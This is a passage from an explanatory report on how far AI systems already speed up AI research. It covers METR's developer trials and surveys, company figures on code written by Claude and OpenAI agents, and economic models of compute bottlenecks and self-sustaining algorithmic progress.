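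The split depends on the tests. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, court opinions and computer code, did worse than the much smaller dataset from 2019, probably because those texts don't help with everyday English questions. A coding test might have ranked the datasets differently. The choice of test may also explain why Gundlach's team could nearly account for the 22,000-fold gain without counting data, since they compared loss on ordinary text, which better-chosen data may barely improve.

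Gundlach partly disagrees with Millidge. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, he estimates that using the same amount of better data improved efficiency only 2- to 4-fold in the years after GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a small dataset, repeating it perhaps 12 times or more. Using more text with fewer repetitions would have helped even if the text were no better, which he counts as better use of data. He finds Millidge's claim more convincing for specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

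The balance between data and model improvements may also depend on scale. Careful filtering helps a small model because its capacity is limited, while a large one can train on a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small scale but became harmful with enough compute. Many improvements to model design made large training runs possible by keeping them stable or fitting them into memory, and a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP shows almost none of that benefit. At the frontier, the 12-fold gain from data could therefore be smaller and the 3.7-fold gain from models larger.

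Most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers can gain only so much by filtering the same archive repeatedly. Synthetic text and paid experts could extend the supply, but the experiment didn't test either. But developers find better filters largely by trying many and training a small model on each result. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested to the authors that automated researchers could do this well. If so, better data might arrive faster once AI systems take over more of the work.

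## How much AI speeds up AI research work

AI systems already write most of the code at some AI companies, but that doesn't show how much they speed up the research. Researchers measure the benefit as *uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance raises the output of a person, a team or a company. Uplift is easiest to measure for a single programming task, because researchers can time people doing it with or without AI. Measuring it for a research project is much harder, because people rarely do the same project twice.

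### Timing programmers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. A second trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the same developers and 47 new ones, and METR (2026) compared the results.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
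|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In the first trial, AI lengthened the developers' tasks by about a fifth, but they thought it had shortened them by about a fifth, a gap of about 40 percentage points. The slowdown is now out of date because it came from the tools of early 2025.

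METR believes developers gain more from AI now, but it doesn't trust the size of the effect measured in its second trial. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

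Suppose AI makes half of a developer's tasks ten times faster and doesn't affect the rest. If the developer submits only the unaffected tasks, the trial will show no benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Some developers worked on other things while an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps) was running, so they couldn't say exactly how long a task had taken.

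METR considers its newer estimates of how much AI speeds up work a likely lower bound. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the data suggest "material acceleration", which may well be true, but the intervals for both estimates include zero. Trials of this kind need people who are willing to work without AI, and such people are getting harder to find.

### Why people overestimate their own gains

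Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but respondents have to imagine how they would have worked without it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median increase was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

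The two measures differ because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher spends 35 hours of a 40-hour week on work that AI doesn't speed up. She spends the other 5 hours using AI to make charts that would have taken 45 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 80 hours, so she is twice as fast. But if the charts are worth only as much as the 5 hours of ordinary work they replaced, she has produced no extra value.

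Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down around the time of the first estimate. The two groups did different work, so the findings could both be right, but the contrast is a reason to be careful with the later figures.

METR has other reasons to suspect that the answers are too high. Its own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. This may be because they knew about the trial, but they may also have overcorrected or done different work. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and half of all respondents regularly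 used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so the sample may contain too many enthusiasts.

Anthropic's staff reported larger gains in a poll of 130 people from its research teams, described in *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, June 2026). The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extras such as charts. Anthropic still expects the real uplift was somewhat lower, because respondents may not have thought carefully about such distinctions.

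Anthropic used an earlier staff survey to support its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR reviewed the argument and objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence. It now advises companies to ask about value rather than speed, and to question managers or people who study productivity instead of relying on workers' views of their own output.

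### What the companies count

AI companies can also examine the work itself. The figures in this part all come from the companies, and outsiders can't reproduce them.

According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that the company added to its shared codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for his company in April.

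Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. More lines aren't necessarily better, and some of the code does work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years.

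Anthropic also tests every new model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. However, the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so the 52-fold result is weak evidence of how much Claude could speed up Anthropic's own training runs.

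Anthropic also tested how well models make research decisions. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

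These results are less impressive than they sound, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a good choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. If that figure also holds for Mythos Preview, the model would win more than half of a mixed set only if the researcher could have done better in over two thirds of the cases. The improvement between models is more informative than the score, although a Claude judge may favor suggestions that resemble its own.

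In ordinary use, people still do most of the planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

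Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based the index behind these figures on internal documents and messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

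The index measures a share of work rather than a gain in speed. Even if the 26% took no human time and the rest took as long as before, people would get through the work only 1.35 times as fast, since 1 / 0.74 is 1.35. The large share at AL3 presumably saves time too, but the index doesn't show how much. The share led by Claude can also grow because Claude does extra work without replacing any human work.

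*Research acceleration* (2026) describes OpenAI's progress toward its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says it has met the goal, though Gear Live (2026) points out that the company set the goal, defined it and measured the result itself.

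OpenAI's AI research intern needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The agents mostly wrote code, ran evaluations, monitored training runs and fixed technical problems, and did little high-level planning.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active researcher at OpenAI in August was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Researchers were using agents more, but they also had much more compute, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from the agents.

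In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents spent more than $600 a day on tokens, and the top tenth spent over $7,000, according to Gear Live. METR assumes that a junior AI researcher costs $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. The suspicion that companies spend little on inference for research compared with staff may therefore be out of date, although OpenAI's own cost per token may be lower than the price it charges customers.

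The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding inference also shows how quickly researchers adopted agents. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. Neither the spending nor the rise measures how much more research the researchers completed.

### From faster tasks to faster projects

If half the work in a project becomes 10 times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.8 times faster. A ten-week project, for example, might involve five weeks of programming and five weeks of other work. With AI, the programming takes half a week and the project takes five and a half. The general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is

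speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

where p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up and k is how many times faster that part becomes.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

In the ten-week example, even instant programming would raise the speed-up only from 1.8 to 2, because the other work now takes up five of the five and a half weeks.

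Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, so Claude checks proposed changes too. In a test on past code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. If programming takes much less time, researchers can try ideas that used to take too long, or start a second project while agents work on the first. Some of that extra work is valuable, so the gain in output could exceed the formula's result. But testing more ideas takes more experiments, and the compute for them may run short, as the next section discusses.

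The same arithmetic applies to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training method with two necessary processes. If each uses 1 unit of compute and AI cuts the compute for only the second one to a tenth, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1, again a 1.8-fold gain. They call such a burst of progress a "growth spurt". It ends when the process that AI can't improve accounts for nearly all the compute used. It can also end at a natural limit. For example, software that already runs a chip at 50% of its top speed can get at most twice as fast.

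Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where ideas are cheap to check, such as ways to make a trained model run faster. A new architecture is harder to check because developers may need an expensive training run to find out whether it works.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, worked on a problem whose solutions are easy to check. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. The system made an important routine in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster. This reduced total training time by 1%, so the routine must have taken up only about 5% of that time. A 1% saving on a very large training run is still worth a lot of money. Google DeepMind also said that such work now took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of experts' time.

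### What agents can do for a given budget

Success stories like AlphaEvolve's don't show what agents typically achieve, because developers are less likely to publish failures. METR therefore proposed comparing agents with people at the same cost. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice for smaller budgets and the person for larger ones.

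METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun. Each started from a record of about 86 seconds, set in March 2026, and could use 32 H100 chips and spend up to $10,000 on tokens and computing over five days. To estimate what people would have achieved, METR used its figure of roughly $2,500 in labor for each 1% gain in speed.

Training times vary from run to run, so METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. These reruns showed that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. METR also tested different assumptions about the cost of human work for the best two.

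| Model | Confirmed speed-up | Horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | $2,500 per 1% | $10,000 per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

The horizons depend on an uncertain estimate of human effort. METR thinks this estimate is probably too low because it leaves out the earlier research that inspired some contributions and much of the time people spent thinking and talking, so the true horizons could be longer.

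The gains are small. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would yield a gain of about 4%, and people have put roughly $250,000 of labor into the NanoGPT contest. METR concludes that agents working alone have had minimal effect on the contest's progress. The 52-fold gain in Anthropic's test came from code with a lot of room for improvement, while dozens of people had already spent almost two years speeding up the NanoGPT code.

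The contest's maintainer would accept about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. His favorite idea was a better way of loading training data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing the training steps. But GPT-5.5 also tried about 650 variants, mostly small changes to settings, which the maintainer said were less useful for other models. He rejected some of these changes because they worked only for the contest's exact target score.

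A better setup might have made the agents cheaper to run, since experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR doubts a better setup would have led to much larger improvements. The starting code already included some contributions from AI, which may have left fewer improvements for the agents to find. The test also didn't measure how much people could achieve with the same agents as assistants.

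Even if an agent achieves more than a person for $1,000, running it twice doesn't double the gain. Cunningham and Shetty's *apple-picking model*, which METR uses to interpret its results, offers an explanation. It compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. The agent picks quickly but can reach only the low branches, while a person picks more slowly but can reach higher ones.

In an invented example, an agent can find three 1% improvements for $200 each. People can find those and many others for $2,500 each. The agent gains 3% for $600, and running it again adds nothing. People need $7,500 to reach the same 3%, and that amount is the expenditure horizon. A company that uses the agent first and then switches to people saves $6,900.

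In the model, earlier work by agents on a problem reduces their advantage over people, because the agents have already found the easier improvements. Earlier work by people doesn't affect the comparison. An agent may therefore do very well on a problem that no agent has tried, but add little to one that similar agents have worked on for months. A more capable agent could find harder improvements and produce another burst of gains.

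If an agent's returns to spending no longer fell faster than people's, people would not catch up at any budget, and there would be no expenditure horizon. METR says that if this happened throughout frontier AI research, it would count as automated AI research by many definitions.

### Whole research projects

The speedrun has a fixed goal and a score that a computer can check. In most research, people also have to decide which question to ask and whether to believe the answer.

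In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

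The agents came up with hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with each other. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. The agents also had far more working time than the two people they were compared with, who would work about 80 hours in a week. At METR's assumed wage, those 80 hours would cost $12,000, so the difference in cost was smaller than the difference in working time.

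One experiment can't show how often agents would succeed on other problems. In Anthropic's everyday research, AI still contributes mainly by helping researchers rather than by working alone, according to Globaia's summary of METR's November 2026 assessment of the company. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training.

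## Whether research is held back by computing for experiments

If AI gives researchers more ideas than their company has chips to test, some ideas will have to wait. How much this slows research depends on how well additional thinking can substitute for the experiments they can't run.

### Where the research compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which cost about $5 billion in total. The total is based on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shared with investors. These listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the cost was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion for research.

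The cost of the final runs is also an estimate, and much of it depends on the estimate for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumes that GPT-4.5's final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The low figures together give a cost of $130 million, and the high ones give $1.2 billion. Even at the high end, final runs would have accounted for well under half of the $5 billion.

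Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this spending with the estimated cost of the models each company had released.

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
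| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Followers may spend less on experiments because they can copy what worked for the leaders, but three companies are too few to tell. MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar split for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models.

The remaining 80 to 90% includes generating synthetic data and training models that the company never releases, as well as experiments. These are shares of money rather than operations, and chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or after a failed job. If OpenAI's other work ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, it would still account for about 82% of the operations.

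Anthropic's figures are newer but less detailed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. The filing doesn't separate experiments from final training runs. According to the filing, customers wanted more compute than Anthropic had, so an experiment there may take chips away from paying customers.

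Spending this much on experiments shows that companies find them valuable. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, the share of its research budget that goes to an input equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. For a company that spends two thirds of its research budget on compute, 1% more compute should add about 0.67% to its research effort. But this holds only for small changes from today's mix, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if AI multiplied the supply of researchers while the number of chips stayed the same.

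### Ten times the researchers on the same chips

Whether computing for experiments holds back research depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists define it by how a company responds to prices. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, and the company responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. With complements, such as cooks and stoves, adding more of one soon stops helping unless there is also more of the other.

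The usual formula has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

R = (γ × E^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

R is research effort, E is experimental compute, L is research labor (from people or AI systems), and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. The weight γ sets how much compute counts relative to labor. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, where R = E^γ × L^(1 − γ) replaces it.

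The table gives equal weight to both inputs and starts with one unit of each. Labor then grows while compute stays at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labor × 2 | Labor × 10 | Labor × 100 | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the labor raises research effort 1.8-fold, and no amount of labor can raise it more than 2-fold. After that tenfold increase, a further 1% increase in labor adds only about 0.09% to research effort, compared with 0.76% at an elasticity of 2.

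Any elasticity below 1 limits what labor can achieve alone, but the limit may be very high. The second row is a case from Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. He calculates that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Economists would call that a bottleneck, but a company that reached even a third of that speedup would make ten years of progress in one. At an elasticity of 0.9, the limit would be 512-fold. The severity of the bottleneck therefore depends on how strongly compute and labor complement each other.

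### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies responded by greatly increasing their compute per employee, that suggests the two are substitutes. The equation is

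ln(E / L) = constant + σ × ln(w / r)

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, chip rents from Epoch AI, and wages from financial statements or, where there were none, from job postings and salary websites.

This version gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. The two appear to be strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would do little to hold back research by a large AI workforce.

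The second version counts experiments instead of operations. It divides a company's research compute by its training compute, which gives the number of frontier-sized experiments the company could run. The elasticity is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

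The two versions disagree because the price of an operation fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. If operations become ten times cheaper and the largest training run becomes fifty times larger, a full-sized experiment costs five times as much. In the first version, companies bought more computing as it got cheaper, as they would if it were a good substitute for researchers' labor. In the second, they kept paying for experiments whose price was rising faster than wages, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

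More observations of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the data lack the most important variable, research compute over time. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company and in every year, based on a single press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Any other constant fraction would give the same estimate, but a fraction that changed over the years could make both answers wrong.

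The assumption weakens the second version most, because it fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments at the same value every year, although that number is supposed to be one of the two inputs. Once the equation also accounts for training compute, headcount is the only part of E / L that can still vary. An elasticity near zero therefore means only that headcount hardly changed with relative prices, and these companies had many other reasons to hire.

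The first version also has a weakness. If raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the answer, but the answer changes completely. This test isn't decisive either, because the research compute figures are themselves a fraction of training compute. Whitfill and Wu report that their results stay qualitatively the same in every check, which slightly overstates how stable they are. When they calculate compute prices differently, the first version gives 0.89, which would make the inputs weak complements. With data only from 2020 on, it gives 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is too imprecise to show whether the true value is above or below 1.

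Compute per employee may instead have grown simply because companies learned that larger models work better and bought more chips, regardless of what researchers cost. Whitfill and Wu list this kind of problem among their caveats, and Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Later work has mostly left the question open. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from the limited data that software improvements alone couldn't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but says nobody knows whether they must. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does not model bottlenecks in experimental compute.

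### Do new methods need large tests?

Computing for experiments could be a bottleneck because small tests can mislead. Some methods help more, or less, as models grow, so a company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run will want to try its changes at close to full size. Each of these tests becomes more expensive as the largest runs grow.

Researchers can reduce the compute they need by extrapolating from smaller experiments. If they can reliably predict full-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size, the compute for one frontier-sized experiment is enough for a thousand useful ones. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their second version and show that it makes no difference to their estimate as long as it stays constant. It would matter if AI systems doing research became better at extrapolating than people are. As the AI improved, the same chips could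 then run more and more useful experiments, and a lack of compute would limit research less.

Choosing experiments well has a similar effect. *TasteVal* (2026) tests this skill by having an AI system decide which experiments to run and interpret the results, while a separate agent writes the code. The system has 40 hours on a single H100 and up to 120 hours of elapsed time to get the best score it can, so it can't succeed by trying everything.

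Agents can reduce the compute they use, but their results may be worse. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents, 95 runs used less than a quarter of their compute budget but still completed 40 experiments each, by choosing less compute-intensive methods. Runs that used more of the budget tended to score higher, even when the agent and the model it worked on were the same, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs. That doesn't prove that compute caused the better scores, because an agent whose search is going well may keep going and so use more compute.

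Better algorithms also reduce the computing power an experiment needs. Forethought argues that they have done so in the past and could let research keep speeding up on fixed hardware. Whitfill and Wu's second version implies that better algorithms wouldn't help, because they improve the experiment and the frontier model equally. Suppose a company has enough computing power for ten frontier-sized experiments, and its algorithms become twice as efficient. It can now run twenty experiments on models as good as its old best one, but still only ten on models as good as its new best one. The two views differ over whether a new idea has to be shown to work on the newest model before researchers can trust it. A faster way of multiplying matrices can be tested on last year's model, but a training method that depends on abilities only the newest model has must be tested on that model.

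Compute per researcher has risen enormously since 2014, which seems to count against a low elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, additional compute should have become nearly worthless long ago, and companies evidently don't think it has. This argument is much weaker if the real input is the number of frontier-sized experiments, which may not have risen much because those experiments also became larger.

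### What 36 past innovations needed

If new methods usually need large experiments, past ones should have needed them too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments described in the original paper and, where possible, recorded the combined speed of the chips.

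About half of the innovations took no more compute than training GPT-2 (roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP), and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The original Transformer paper supports this conclusion well, since its experiments took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips that are now long out of date.

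However, the two halves only partly overlap. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, mainly because they reorganise a calculation without changing its result, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. But several of these nine are ways of splitting a model across many chips, and developing one of them took hardware equivalent to nearly 500 H100s. By a count from Barnett's table, a laboratory with eight H100s and a GPT-2-sized computing budget could have developed only 12 to 14 of the 36.

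The small projects are also mostly old. All eight of the table's innovations from 2024 exceeded the GPT-2 limit, and their median was about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 60 times the limit. Barnett finds that compute per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that needed almost no operations.

This growth may have been necessary, or researchers may just have used the larger machines they had. Either way, it is slower than the four- to fivefold yearly growth of frontier training runs, so the typical published experiment has been shrinking relative to those runs. This is some evidence against the assumption that experiments must grow in proportion to frontier runs.

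Even the recent projects look inexpensive. Performing 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP costs about $270,000 on a chip that runs at a quarter of its peak speed and rents for $2 an hour, both within the ranges that Denain and Wu assume. OpenAI's $5 billion would have paid for more than 18,000 such projects in 2024. Nobody thinks the company produced close to 18,000 innovations, so most of the money must have gone to things that Barnett's table leaves out.

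One omission from Barnett's figures is failed experiments, because papers mostly describe what worked. Barnett calls the figures a lower bound on the compute researchers used, although the researchers might have managed with less if they had needed to. As a rough check, multiplying every entry by ten to allow for unreported work reduces the number of innovations within the GPT-2 limit from 21 to 15. Most still fit, but nine of those 15 are the innovations that needed almost no operations.

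Testing at scale is a more serious omission. The Transformer took little compute to invent, but experiments on eight chips couldn't have shown how large its advantage would become. Other people found that out later with far more compute, none of which is counted in the Transformer's entry. The work behind Chinchilla, which corrected the balance between model size and training text, had to compare models of many sizes and took about 2,600 times as much compute as the Transformer paper. The MIT ablation study attributed most of the gains before 2023 to these two inventions.

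Barnett also drew the list from methods that Meta and DeepSeek had already picked. Researchers in 2017 had no such list and had to find the few ideas that would work at scale among many more that looked just as good in small tests. Barnett's catalogue is good evidence that inventing a method often takes little compute. It is much weaker evidence of how much compute it takes to find out which inventions to keep, and a company with a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips would have no trouble inventing methods.

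The catalogue also covers only published work on pretraining. Barnett points out that researchers short of compute would probably adapt by running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones earlier and looking for different kinds of methods. Past records can't show how well that would work.

### Trials that could measure it

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that further analysis of such records would reveal little more and that researchers should run experiments instead. They proposed giving different researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress each made. They also wanted to test how well algorithms carry over from small training runs to large ones, and how much software progress comes from better data.

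The MIT ablation study and the data experiment on Dwarkesh Patel's website have since covered parts of the last two, but both were run far below frontier scale. Nobody seems to have published a trial with randomly assigned compute budgets. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such a trial as missing evidence, in their case one that would vary labor as well as compute, and noted that it would be expensive.

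They suggest two cheaper substitutes. One is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But no manager can guess precisely enough to distinguish a low elasticity from a high one. In the CES table, doubling labor raises research effort 1.33-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.46-fold at an elasticity of 2. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the answers much better (1.8-fold against 4.3-fold), but managers have no experience of such a change.

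The other substitute is to use AI agents in place of human researchers, which makes tenfold changes affordable. *RSIGym* (2026) already provides part of the software for this. It gives a research agent a fixed budget and charges it for generating data, training models and evaluating them. When the money runs out, even a training run in progress stops. An experimenter can change the budget and leave everything else the same. To estimate the elasticity of substitution, the experimenter would also have to vary the amount of AI labor separately, for instance by changing the number of agents.

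Such a trial would measure how well agents working on small models replace experiments with thought. It couldn't show whether their discoveries would hold up in a frontier training run. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing this takes enough compute for a frontier run, which only a handful of companies have, and that these companies would have to divert chips from their own research or their customers.

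## When the software loop would sustain itself

With a fixed number of chips and people, the software loop keeps accelerating only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the research gets harder. Adding AI to economists' standard model of how research gets harder gives a condition that researchers can compare with data.

### Research without AI

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

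dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and L is research labor. The exponent λ is the elasticity of discovery with respect to labor, which may be below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the yearly growth rate, L^λ / A^β. If both exponents are 1, then once efficiency has doubled, the same researchers achieve only half the growth rate, and the field needs twice as many people to keep its old pace. If β were zero, a fixed team could keep efficiency growing at a constant rate forever. If β were negative, progress would accelerate even without AI, because past discoveries would make further ones so much easier.

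In practice β seems to be positive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied a range of industries, products and firms, and found research productivity falling sharply in all of them. Keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of software and AI algorithms also find that past discoveries don't help enough to sustain acceleration by themselves.

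### Adding AI to the researchers

Once AI systems help with research, better algorithms affect discovery in two ways. They leave harder problems, as before, but they also raise AI capability, which speeds up research. Elasticities multiply along a chain, and separate chains add up. The total response of discovery to efficiency is therefore

(1 − β) + (response of discovery to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency)

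Progress accelerates by itself if this total is greater than 1. In the earlier invented example, 1% more efficiency made research 0.6% faster through better AI. If β is 0.5, the part without AI contributes another 0.5. The total is 1.1, so discovery rises faster than efficiency and the growth rate keeps increasing. If AI contributed only 0.4, the total would be 0.9 and growth would slow.

To connect this to data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes

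return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The *return to research* is λ / β, where λ is now the elasticity of discovery with respect to all research effort. If the return is 2, efficiency eventually doubles twice each time research effort doubles. The return can be estimated from past growth rates. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, growth in research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The return is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

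The response of research effort to capability is how much more research a company gets done when its models improve slightly but its staff and chips stay the same. The response of capability to efficiency is how much better a model the company can train when its algorithms improve but its training compute stays the same.

### Fading, steady and accelerating growth

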